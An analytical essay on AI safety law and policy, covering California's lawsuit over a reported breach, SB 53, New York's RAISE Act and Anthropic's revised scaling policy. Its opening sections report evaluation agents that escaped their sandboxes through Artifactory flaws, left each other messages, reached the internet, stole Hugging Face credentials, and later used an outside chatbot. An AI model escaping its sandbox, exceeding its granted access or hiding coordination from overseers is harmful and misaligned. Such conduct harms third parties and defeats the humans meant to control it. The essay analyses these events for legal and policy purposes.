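Nobody has publicly established who left the internet connection open in Irregular's tests. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI ran the test environment itself, but it relied partly on another company's software to keep its models off the internet, and the models also used flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. California sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16, 2026, partly because of the company's public statements about its testing. The case may show whether a court can hold a developer to a safety statement that no law required it to make.

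### The July 2026 breach

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and ran the models with reduced safeguards. Each agent (a copy of a model working by itself on a task) had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these began to look for answers elsewhere.

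The sandboxes had one deliberate opening, which was access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that distributes software packages. OpenAI ran it on its own machines and let it connect to the internet to download packages. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, left messages for each other there and got onto the internet through it. Some then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find solutions there. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agents took credentials for its production systems, but Hugging Face said the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

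OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- On July 4 the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt it and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

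OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Its monitoring raised another alert on July 19, and the next day the company connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had made public on July 16.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The warnings in May and June fall outside that period.

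### How far other companies' flaws excuse OpenAI

An unknown flaw in reputable software is often a good excuse, because reasonable care does not require a business to find every flaw in a well-known product. JFrog was also best placed to fix the flaws.

The excuse is weak here because OpenAI was testing whether its models could find flaws in software, so it should have considered that they might find one in the software separating them from the internet. OpenAI could say that it did not foresee this particular flaw, but the law rarely requires such specific foresight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. It cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy knocked one in. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody could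 have predicted, but the House of Lords still held the employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children played. American courts generally ask a similar question, whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

JFrog supplied Artifactory, a tool for managing packages, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that JFrog knew it was part of a barrier around models trained to attack software. OpenAI chose to use the tool that way and connected it to the internet, though it could have kept the packages on an offline machine. Artifactory's flaws should perhaps reduce OpenAI's responsibility for the first escape in May, but hardly for the attack in July, because by then OpenAI had seen the tool fail and had restarted the tests with a rebuilt copy.

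The agents used two flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets, along with credentials already exposed on the internet. A platform that processes files from strangers should expect some to be malicious, so a court might find that Hugging Face had been careless, although an unknown flaw does not prove carelessness. Hugging Face might then recover less if it sued OpenAI.

Hugging Face's flaws matter much less in the state's case, which is not a claim for that company's losses. They do not affect whether OpenAI misled the public. California also argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's unsafe experiments.

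### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit behind it, the OpenAI Foundation, as defendants. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later, but it does not name JFrog.

California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim, so everything in the right-hand column below is an allegation. The middle column gives OpenAI's version, which no court has tested either.

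| Issue | OpenAI's version | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It reduced the safeguards on purpose, to measure ability, and its isolation failed. | It knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". |
| Early signs | One team saw some of them, but the leaders responding to the July crash did not know what they meant. | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. |
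| Discovery | Its own monitoring led it to the breach on July 19 and 20. | By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. |
| Other incidents | It has found none as severe. | It admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. |
| Public statements | It has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. | It assured the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, which was misleading. |
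| Cooperation | It has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. | It answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. |

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the more than 80 incidents are cases of lost control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Attorney General Rob Bonta's description of the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents" could give the impression of 80 break-ins. The state's better point is that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit.

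In one of its more damaging allegations, the state says that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security in July, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is accurate, those changes had improved OpenAI's ability to detect an escape more than its ability to stop a model.

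California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But a court can also count each communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted brochures and other communications separately. The size of any penalty will probably depend on whether the court counts incidents, statements or the people who received them.

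OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, given what happened to Anthropic's and Meta's models, and it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal. But it does little to answer the deception claim, because failures in competitors' monitoring would not make a statement about OpenAI's own monitoring more accurate.

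In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits in the case. A judge could order better monitoring, and discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Unlike METR, a court can compel documents from a reluctant company. But if OpenAI settles before trial, much of that evidence may stay private. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its files on the breach, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August.

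### How a voluntary safety statement becomes enforceable

Suppose a developer writes on its website that it tests every new model in a sealed environment under constant monitoring. No law required it to write this. To use the statement against the developer under the "fraudulent" part of the Unfair Competition Law, California would have to take roughly these steps:

1. **Show that the statement is commercial speech.** The US Constitution gives companies wide freedom to argue about public issues, but much less freedom to misdescribe their own business to customers. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that Nike's letters and press releases about working conditions at its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. The case settled before any court decided whether Nike's statements were false.
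2. **Show that the statement is specific enough.** "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. "We monitor every test in real time" can be checked against the company's records.
3. **Show that the statement was misleading.** The state compares the words with what the company did. A statement can be literally true and still mislead by leaving something out.
4. **Show that it was likely to deceive a reasonable member of its audience about something that mattered.** The state doesn't have to find a person who believed the statement or lost money because of it, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

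The state can sue on behalf of the public without showing that Hugging Face's users had read anything about OpenAI's sandboxes, which removes much of the difficulty with bystanders. The offence is still the misleading statement, not the break-in, so a developer that made no claims about its testing could have caused the same damage without deceiving anyone.

OpenAI could argue that it did have sandboxes and monitoring, that it never guaranteed they would work, and that it believed its statements when it made them. Good faith is not a complete defence under this law, but it may affect the penalty. Any assurance that OpenAI repeated after late May would be harder to defend, because by then one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet.

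The state may also rely on the law's other two parts. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, so California could point to unauthorised access to computers, though hacking laws usually require knowledge or intent. Courts disagree about what "unfair" means, but one common test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, regardless of what the company promised.

### Public nuisance

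The nuisance claim also concerns conduct. In California, a public nuisance is something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the community shares and affects a considerable number of people. A polluted river is a typical example. California argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the social value of such testing.

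This area of law applies quite well to safety measures that depend on third parties, because a defendant can be liable for helping to create a hazard even if others contributed and the defendant no longer controls what causes the harm. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, although owners who let the paint deteriorate also contributed. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If a court applied that reasoning here, the flaws at JFrog and Hugging Face would probably not defeat the claim.

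However, the nuisance claim stretches the law. Breaking into one company's servers looks more like a wrong against that company than interference with a right that everyone shares, so the state will probably have to rely on the danger to everyone else. It also has to show that there is still something to stop, which is presumably why the complaint includes the September episode. Courts elsewhere have resisted new uses of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of lawful products. The deception claim looks legally safer, but the nuisance claim would do more to establish a duty to test safely.

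### The federal inquiry and the nonprofits' lawsuit

The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation after the breach, though Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC has not published any findings.

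The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, usually through a settlement, and fine the company if it breaks that order. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order, partly over data it had let outside app developers collect. A voluntary promise became a binding duty, but only after two rounds of enforcement over seven years.

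Any order also has to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not give the company a clear enough standard to follow. California's courts don't have to follow that decision, but an order telling OpenAI to "test safely" would face the same objection. A better order would name specific duties, such as having someone outside the project check that a sandbox has no route to the internet.

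Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a broader case in the same court. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies and ask a judge to stop the development of the most advanced models.

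California accuses OpenAI of giving false reassurance, while the nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going very badly at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its planned share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They say these warnings are correct and use them to argue that the companies know they cannot control their systems.

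The nonprofits' case looks harder to win than the state's. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. They would also have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry under a law about business practices. Even a judge who accepted every factual allegation might leave that decision to the legislature.

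### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks. These laws legally require some of what used to be voluntary.

According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish such a framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) describe the law's other main requirements as transparency, reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation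 can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same threshold |
| Framework | Write, publish and follow one | Publish, implement and follow one |
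| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General; the financial regulator also has powers |

The financial regulator's role may turn out to be the most important difference. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the regulator has broad authority to make and enforce rules, so New York could add detailed requirements without passing another law.

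The federal government may challenge both statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

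Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework. Unlike in a deception case, it doesn't have to show that the framework was likely to deceive anyone. The law separately forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Even so, neither of California's two claims against OpenAI is brought directly under SB 53. One reason may be that the statute is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but that would violate SB 53 only if those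 policies were part of the published framework.

Both laws place their duties on the developer. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether its protections work. It doesn't require an evaluator to seal its network or a software supplier to warn developers about flaws. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this statement of intent creates no separate duty of care.

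The wording of a framework therefore determines who bears the risk that a third party fails. If a developer writes "we test models only in sealed environments" and a contractor leaves a connection open, the developer has broken its framework, however careful it was. If it instead writes "we require our evaluators to seal their environments", as its lawyers will prefer, it complies by imposing that requirement, and nobody has broken the statute if the contractor fails.

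### Whether enforcement discourages promises

That preference leads to an objection to the whole approach, which is that companies may promise less if courts punish broken promises. California would have had no deception claim against a developer that had said nothing about its sandboxes. Penalties may lead developers to replace specific commitments with vague ones, which would leave the public with less information and the developers' staff with fewer rules to follow.

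The objection has some force, and it also applies to disclosure. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control, and the number then appeared in the complaint. On September 16 OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Other developers may now hesitate to offer anything similar. The nonprofits' lawsuit adds to the problem because it uses candid warnings as evidence. Warning the public can therefore help show that a company knew of the danger, even though reassuring the public risks a deception claim.

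But the objection assumes the lost promises were worth having. Deception law punishes a company for a promise that misled people, and the company can avoid the penalty by keeping the promise or describing its practice accurately. If a developer that lacks constant monitoring stops claiming to have it, the public is better informed. The real loss is in ambitious promises that a company hopes to keep but might not. These can improve its behaviour even when it falls short, and a cautious lawyer would remove them first.

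Companies also have reasons to keep making promises, because business customers and governments want assurances before they buy and many employees care about safety. Privacy law offers a rough comparison. Companies kept publishing privacy policies after the FTC began to enforce them, but many of the policies are long and heavily qualified. The most likely effect in AI is a similar shift towards careful wording. This shift would be hard to measure because developers also weaken their promises for other reasons, including competition, as Anthropic did when it revised its safety policy in 2026.

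The usual reply is that a statutory minimum keeps developers from avoiding accountability by saying less about safety. SB 53 prevents large developers from staying silent by requiring them to publish a framework that covers a list of topics. A developer can still weaken its commitments, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The reply is weaker on the content of the frameworks. SB 53 specifies which topics a developer must cover but not how safe its practices must be, so a developer can comply by writing a modest framework and following it. A company that wrote an ambitious framework would have more ways to break it, so a milder form of the original objection still applies. The penalties are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with just over $500 million in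 revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

To close the gap, a legislature or regulator would have to set some of the safety requirements itself, for example by requiring an independent check of the network before anyone tests a model without safeguards. Such a duty would apply whatever the company had promised. The risk, which company promises don't carry, is that a rule written in 2026 may suit the models of 2028 badly and a legislature would be slow to change it. New York's regulator could revise such a rule faster, if its powers extend that far. Nuisance and negligence law also apply to companies that promise nothing, but a court usually defines the duty only after somebody has been harmed.

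## Anthropic's 2026 safety policy and promises that depend on competitors

Competition can weaken a developer's promises even when courts play no part. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in 2023. Its main reason was that some of its promises only made sense if other developers made them too. The third parties here are Anthropic's rivals, who have no obligation to Anthropic and may win customers whenever it holds back.

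Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with the argument that the total risk from AI depends on several developers, so if one stops to add protections while the others carry on, the world may end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

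### The collective-action problem

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to train a model that could be dangerous. Each can pause until its protections are ready or go ahead now. The market is worth 10 points. They split it evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one pauses, it gets 1 point and the other gets 9. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pause, 8% if one does and 10% if neither does. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 50 points, so if both pause, each can expect 5 − (2% × 50) = 4 points.

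| | Birch pauses | Birch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | Risk 2%. Alder gets 4, Birch gets 4. | Risk 8%. Alder gets −3, Birch gets 5. |
| **Alder goes ahead** | Risk 8%. Alder gets 5, Birch gets −3. | Risk 10%. Alder gets 0, Birch gets 0. |

Alder does better by going ahead, whatever Birch does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if Birch pauses, and 0 instead of −3 if Birch doesn't. Birch faces the same choice, so both go ahead and end up with the highest risk, although both would prefer a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If Alder paused alone, it would lose 3 points and lower the risk only from 10% to 8%.

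A conditional promise can solve the problem. If Alder promises to pause if and only if Birch does, Birch has to choose between a joint pause worth 4 points and a joint race worth 0, so it should pause. This works only if Alder can see what Birch is doing and Birch believes Alder. Coordination also gets harder with more companies, because if each promises to pause only if all the others do, a single refusal releases every company from its promise.

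Anthropic's claim goes further than this example. If Alder is the more careful company, its pause might raise the risk to, say, 12%, because Birch would then lead the field. The risk would rise only if Alder's research and influence prevent more harm than its models add. The claim is plausible but very hard to test, and a company that wants to keep building models has an interest in believing it.

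### What Anthropic promised before, and what it changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not put the measures in place in time.

The promise always had an exception, though, which grew over time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.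 Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate. Many people still took the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future protections and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, it used to plan to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by states once its models became capable enough. It now recommends this to the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

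Anthropic also added two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for improving safety.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on July 8, 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require a pause.

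### How firmly each part binds Anthropic

The policy mixes promises of very different strength. The table puts them roughly in order, with the firmest at the top.

| Kind of text | Example | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance duties** | Keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Let staff report breaches anonymously. Commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. | To do these things, whatever competitors do |
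| **Company plans** | Keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as those it activated in May 2025. | To carry them out whatever competitors do, without guaranteeing that they will be enough |
| **Competitor-dependent commitments** | Delay a model if Anthropic is clearly ahead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. | To act if certain conditions are met, which Anthropic judges |
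| **Protections described in a Risk Report** | Keep using a filter that the latest report describes. | To keep them or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report |
| **Roadmap goals** | Find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than outside testers do. | To grade its progress in public; the goals are not "hard commitments" |
| **Industry-wide recommendations** | Protect model weights against theft by states. | To promote them, but not to follow them alone |

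Under the fourth row, Anthropic can remove a filter that it described in a Risk Report and still comply with the policy by reporting the change, perhaps months later. For lasting changes, it promises only to try hard to ensure that they do not significantly increase the risk.

Roadmap goals can still be useful. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company planned to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and reported that it had met the goal on October 6, 2026. An outsider could at least have noticed a missed deadline, although Anthropic judged whether it had met the goal.

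Even the governance duties are voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to any part of the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and is intended to be independent of investors. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company can veto it.

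The policy is also separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, so breaking the policy does not in itself break that law. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and a different one "for real". Keeping the two separate lets Anthropic be more ambitious in the voluntary policy, but it also makes its most interesting promises the hardest to enforce.

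### The threshold for automated AI research

The policy lists Anthropic's own plan for each dangerous ability beside its recommendation for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can do AI research, because such systems could make every other danger arrive sooner.

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

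| Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|
| Run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. | Make a strong argument that no users, even with a leading state behind them, become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. |
| Record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. | Make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. |
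| Assess its models' behaviour systematically and test whether its methods catch problems. | Make a strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence. |

The left column lists work to do, and the right column lists results to show. Anthropic could finish everything on the left and still be unable to make any of the arguments on the right. Reed and colleagues distinguish duties to take care from duties to achieve an outcome. In those terms, Anthropic has promised to take care but has recommended outcomes rather than promised them.

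On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, without saying which models or when. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's pace and the second is about a single model.

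Outside evidence suggests that it was a close call whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

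### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to the policy contains the three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them use the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What triggers it | Who judges the evidence | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is in the lead** | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | Anthropic | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
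| **Competitors have strong safety measures** | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument. | Anthropic | Yes, until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| **A competitor has a better protection** | There is strong evidence that a competitor's protection is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it for similar or less cost and effort. | Anthropic | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |

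Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. An outside reviewer may criticise the result but cannot overrule it.

The scenarios leave out the most likely situation. Suppose that Anthropic and four competitors are all a few months from a highly capable model, and that three of the competitors can make a strong argument for safety but the fourth cannot. Anthropic has no duty to delay on the ground of being clearly ahead, because it is not. The scenario in which all competitors have strong safety measures does not apply either. Anthropic would have to copy a better protection if the burden were small enough, but it would not necessarily have to delay anything. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which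 is a stated aim and not a commitment.

This follows from the collective-action argument that restraint is pointless if a competitor is careless. It also means that the least careful serious competitor can release Anthropic from its duty to match the others.

The promise about being in the lead is similarly weak because it lapses when a competitor catches up, whether or not the risk is contained. Anthropic may never have a large enough lead for the promise to apply. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company's lead to be less than a month by the time it wants to use it. Anthropic seems to have had a longer lead earlier in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that holding one model back from February to June probably used up much of a "several-month" lead. It is unclear whether a few months would be enough,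 because the policy does not define "soon".

"Highly capable" describes a model, but when Anthropic declared in November that the threshold had been met, it cited its pace and the models it expects, without naming one. It could argue that it does not yet have a highly capable model. But the scenario also covers a model that it is about to develop, and the company has told investors that it expects such models at some point. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.

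A duty that depends on "strong evidence" about competitors gives Anthropic little reason to look for that evidence. Competitors keep much of their security work secret, for both good and bad reasons, so Anthropic could honestly remain unsure about them for years.

### Decisions that rest on marginal risk

In the example of Alder and Birch, the risk is 10% if both go ahead and 8% if only Birch does. Alder could therefore say that its decision adds just 2 percentage points. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for this kind of argument, which defends its models on the ground that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

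Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk, it must also explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

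This does constrain Anthropic, because the company must admit a high absolute risk and two more bodies get a chance to refuse. But Anthropic decides whether the argument played a "major role", and no outside regulator takes part.

A deeper flaw in the argument is that every developer can use it. Birch can also say that it adds only 2 points. Together the two companies seem to account for 4 points, yet the risk would have fallen by 8 if both had paused. This is a numerical version of Thompson's objection to the excuse that someone else would have done it. Marginal risk may be the right thing for one company to consider when it cannot influence the others, but it is a poor way to divide responsibility among all of them afterwards.

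### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the study that scored frameworks

Other developers' frameworks have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge it publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the competitor's.

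That design resembles Anthropic's old policy, since OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it. However, OpenAI's minimum is to be more protective than the competitor, which requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The company recommended certain protections to the industry as a whole, because they do little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. It set out no procedure comparable to OpenAI's for announcing that it had relied on this clause. Of the three companies, only Anthropic lists situations in which its competitors' good behaviour would oblige it to delay.

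In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company's score on each criterion, the researchers gave reasons and suggested improvements.

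Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 51%. Its difference from the median would be largest in governance, where it would score 75% and the median was 20%.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The researchers accept that this flexibility may be practical when the technology is so uncertain. But it makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

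The exact scores should be treated with some caution. The researchers counted whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that written commitments may not match practice. All six did the work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and three had helped write the framework they took their criteria from. A low score therefore partly means that a company had not adopted their preferred approach. The finding about wording is more reliable, because anyone can check it against the documents.

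The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% does not describe version 3. The new version would probably gain points for its Risk Reports and lose some for dropping the promise to pause.

### The case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks the old policy worked well in places. It led many parts of the company to cooperate on making the models resistant to chemical and biological misuse, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. But he found that rigid promises are harder to get right than he had thought.

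His main example is security. He says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, the company would cross thresholds that would require protecting model weights against states. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models almost as severely. Anthropic (2026) adds that RAND, a US research institute, says the highest security level it defines is not currently possible, and that reaching it would probably require government help.

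Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that paused on this evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

Another argument is that a promise to pause discourages honest assessment. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, the people who assess the model have a strong reason to find that it has not. Williams and Freund agree, and see three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

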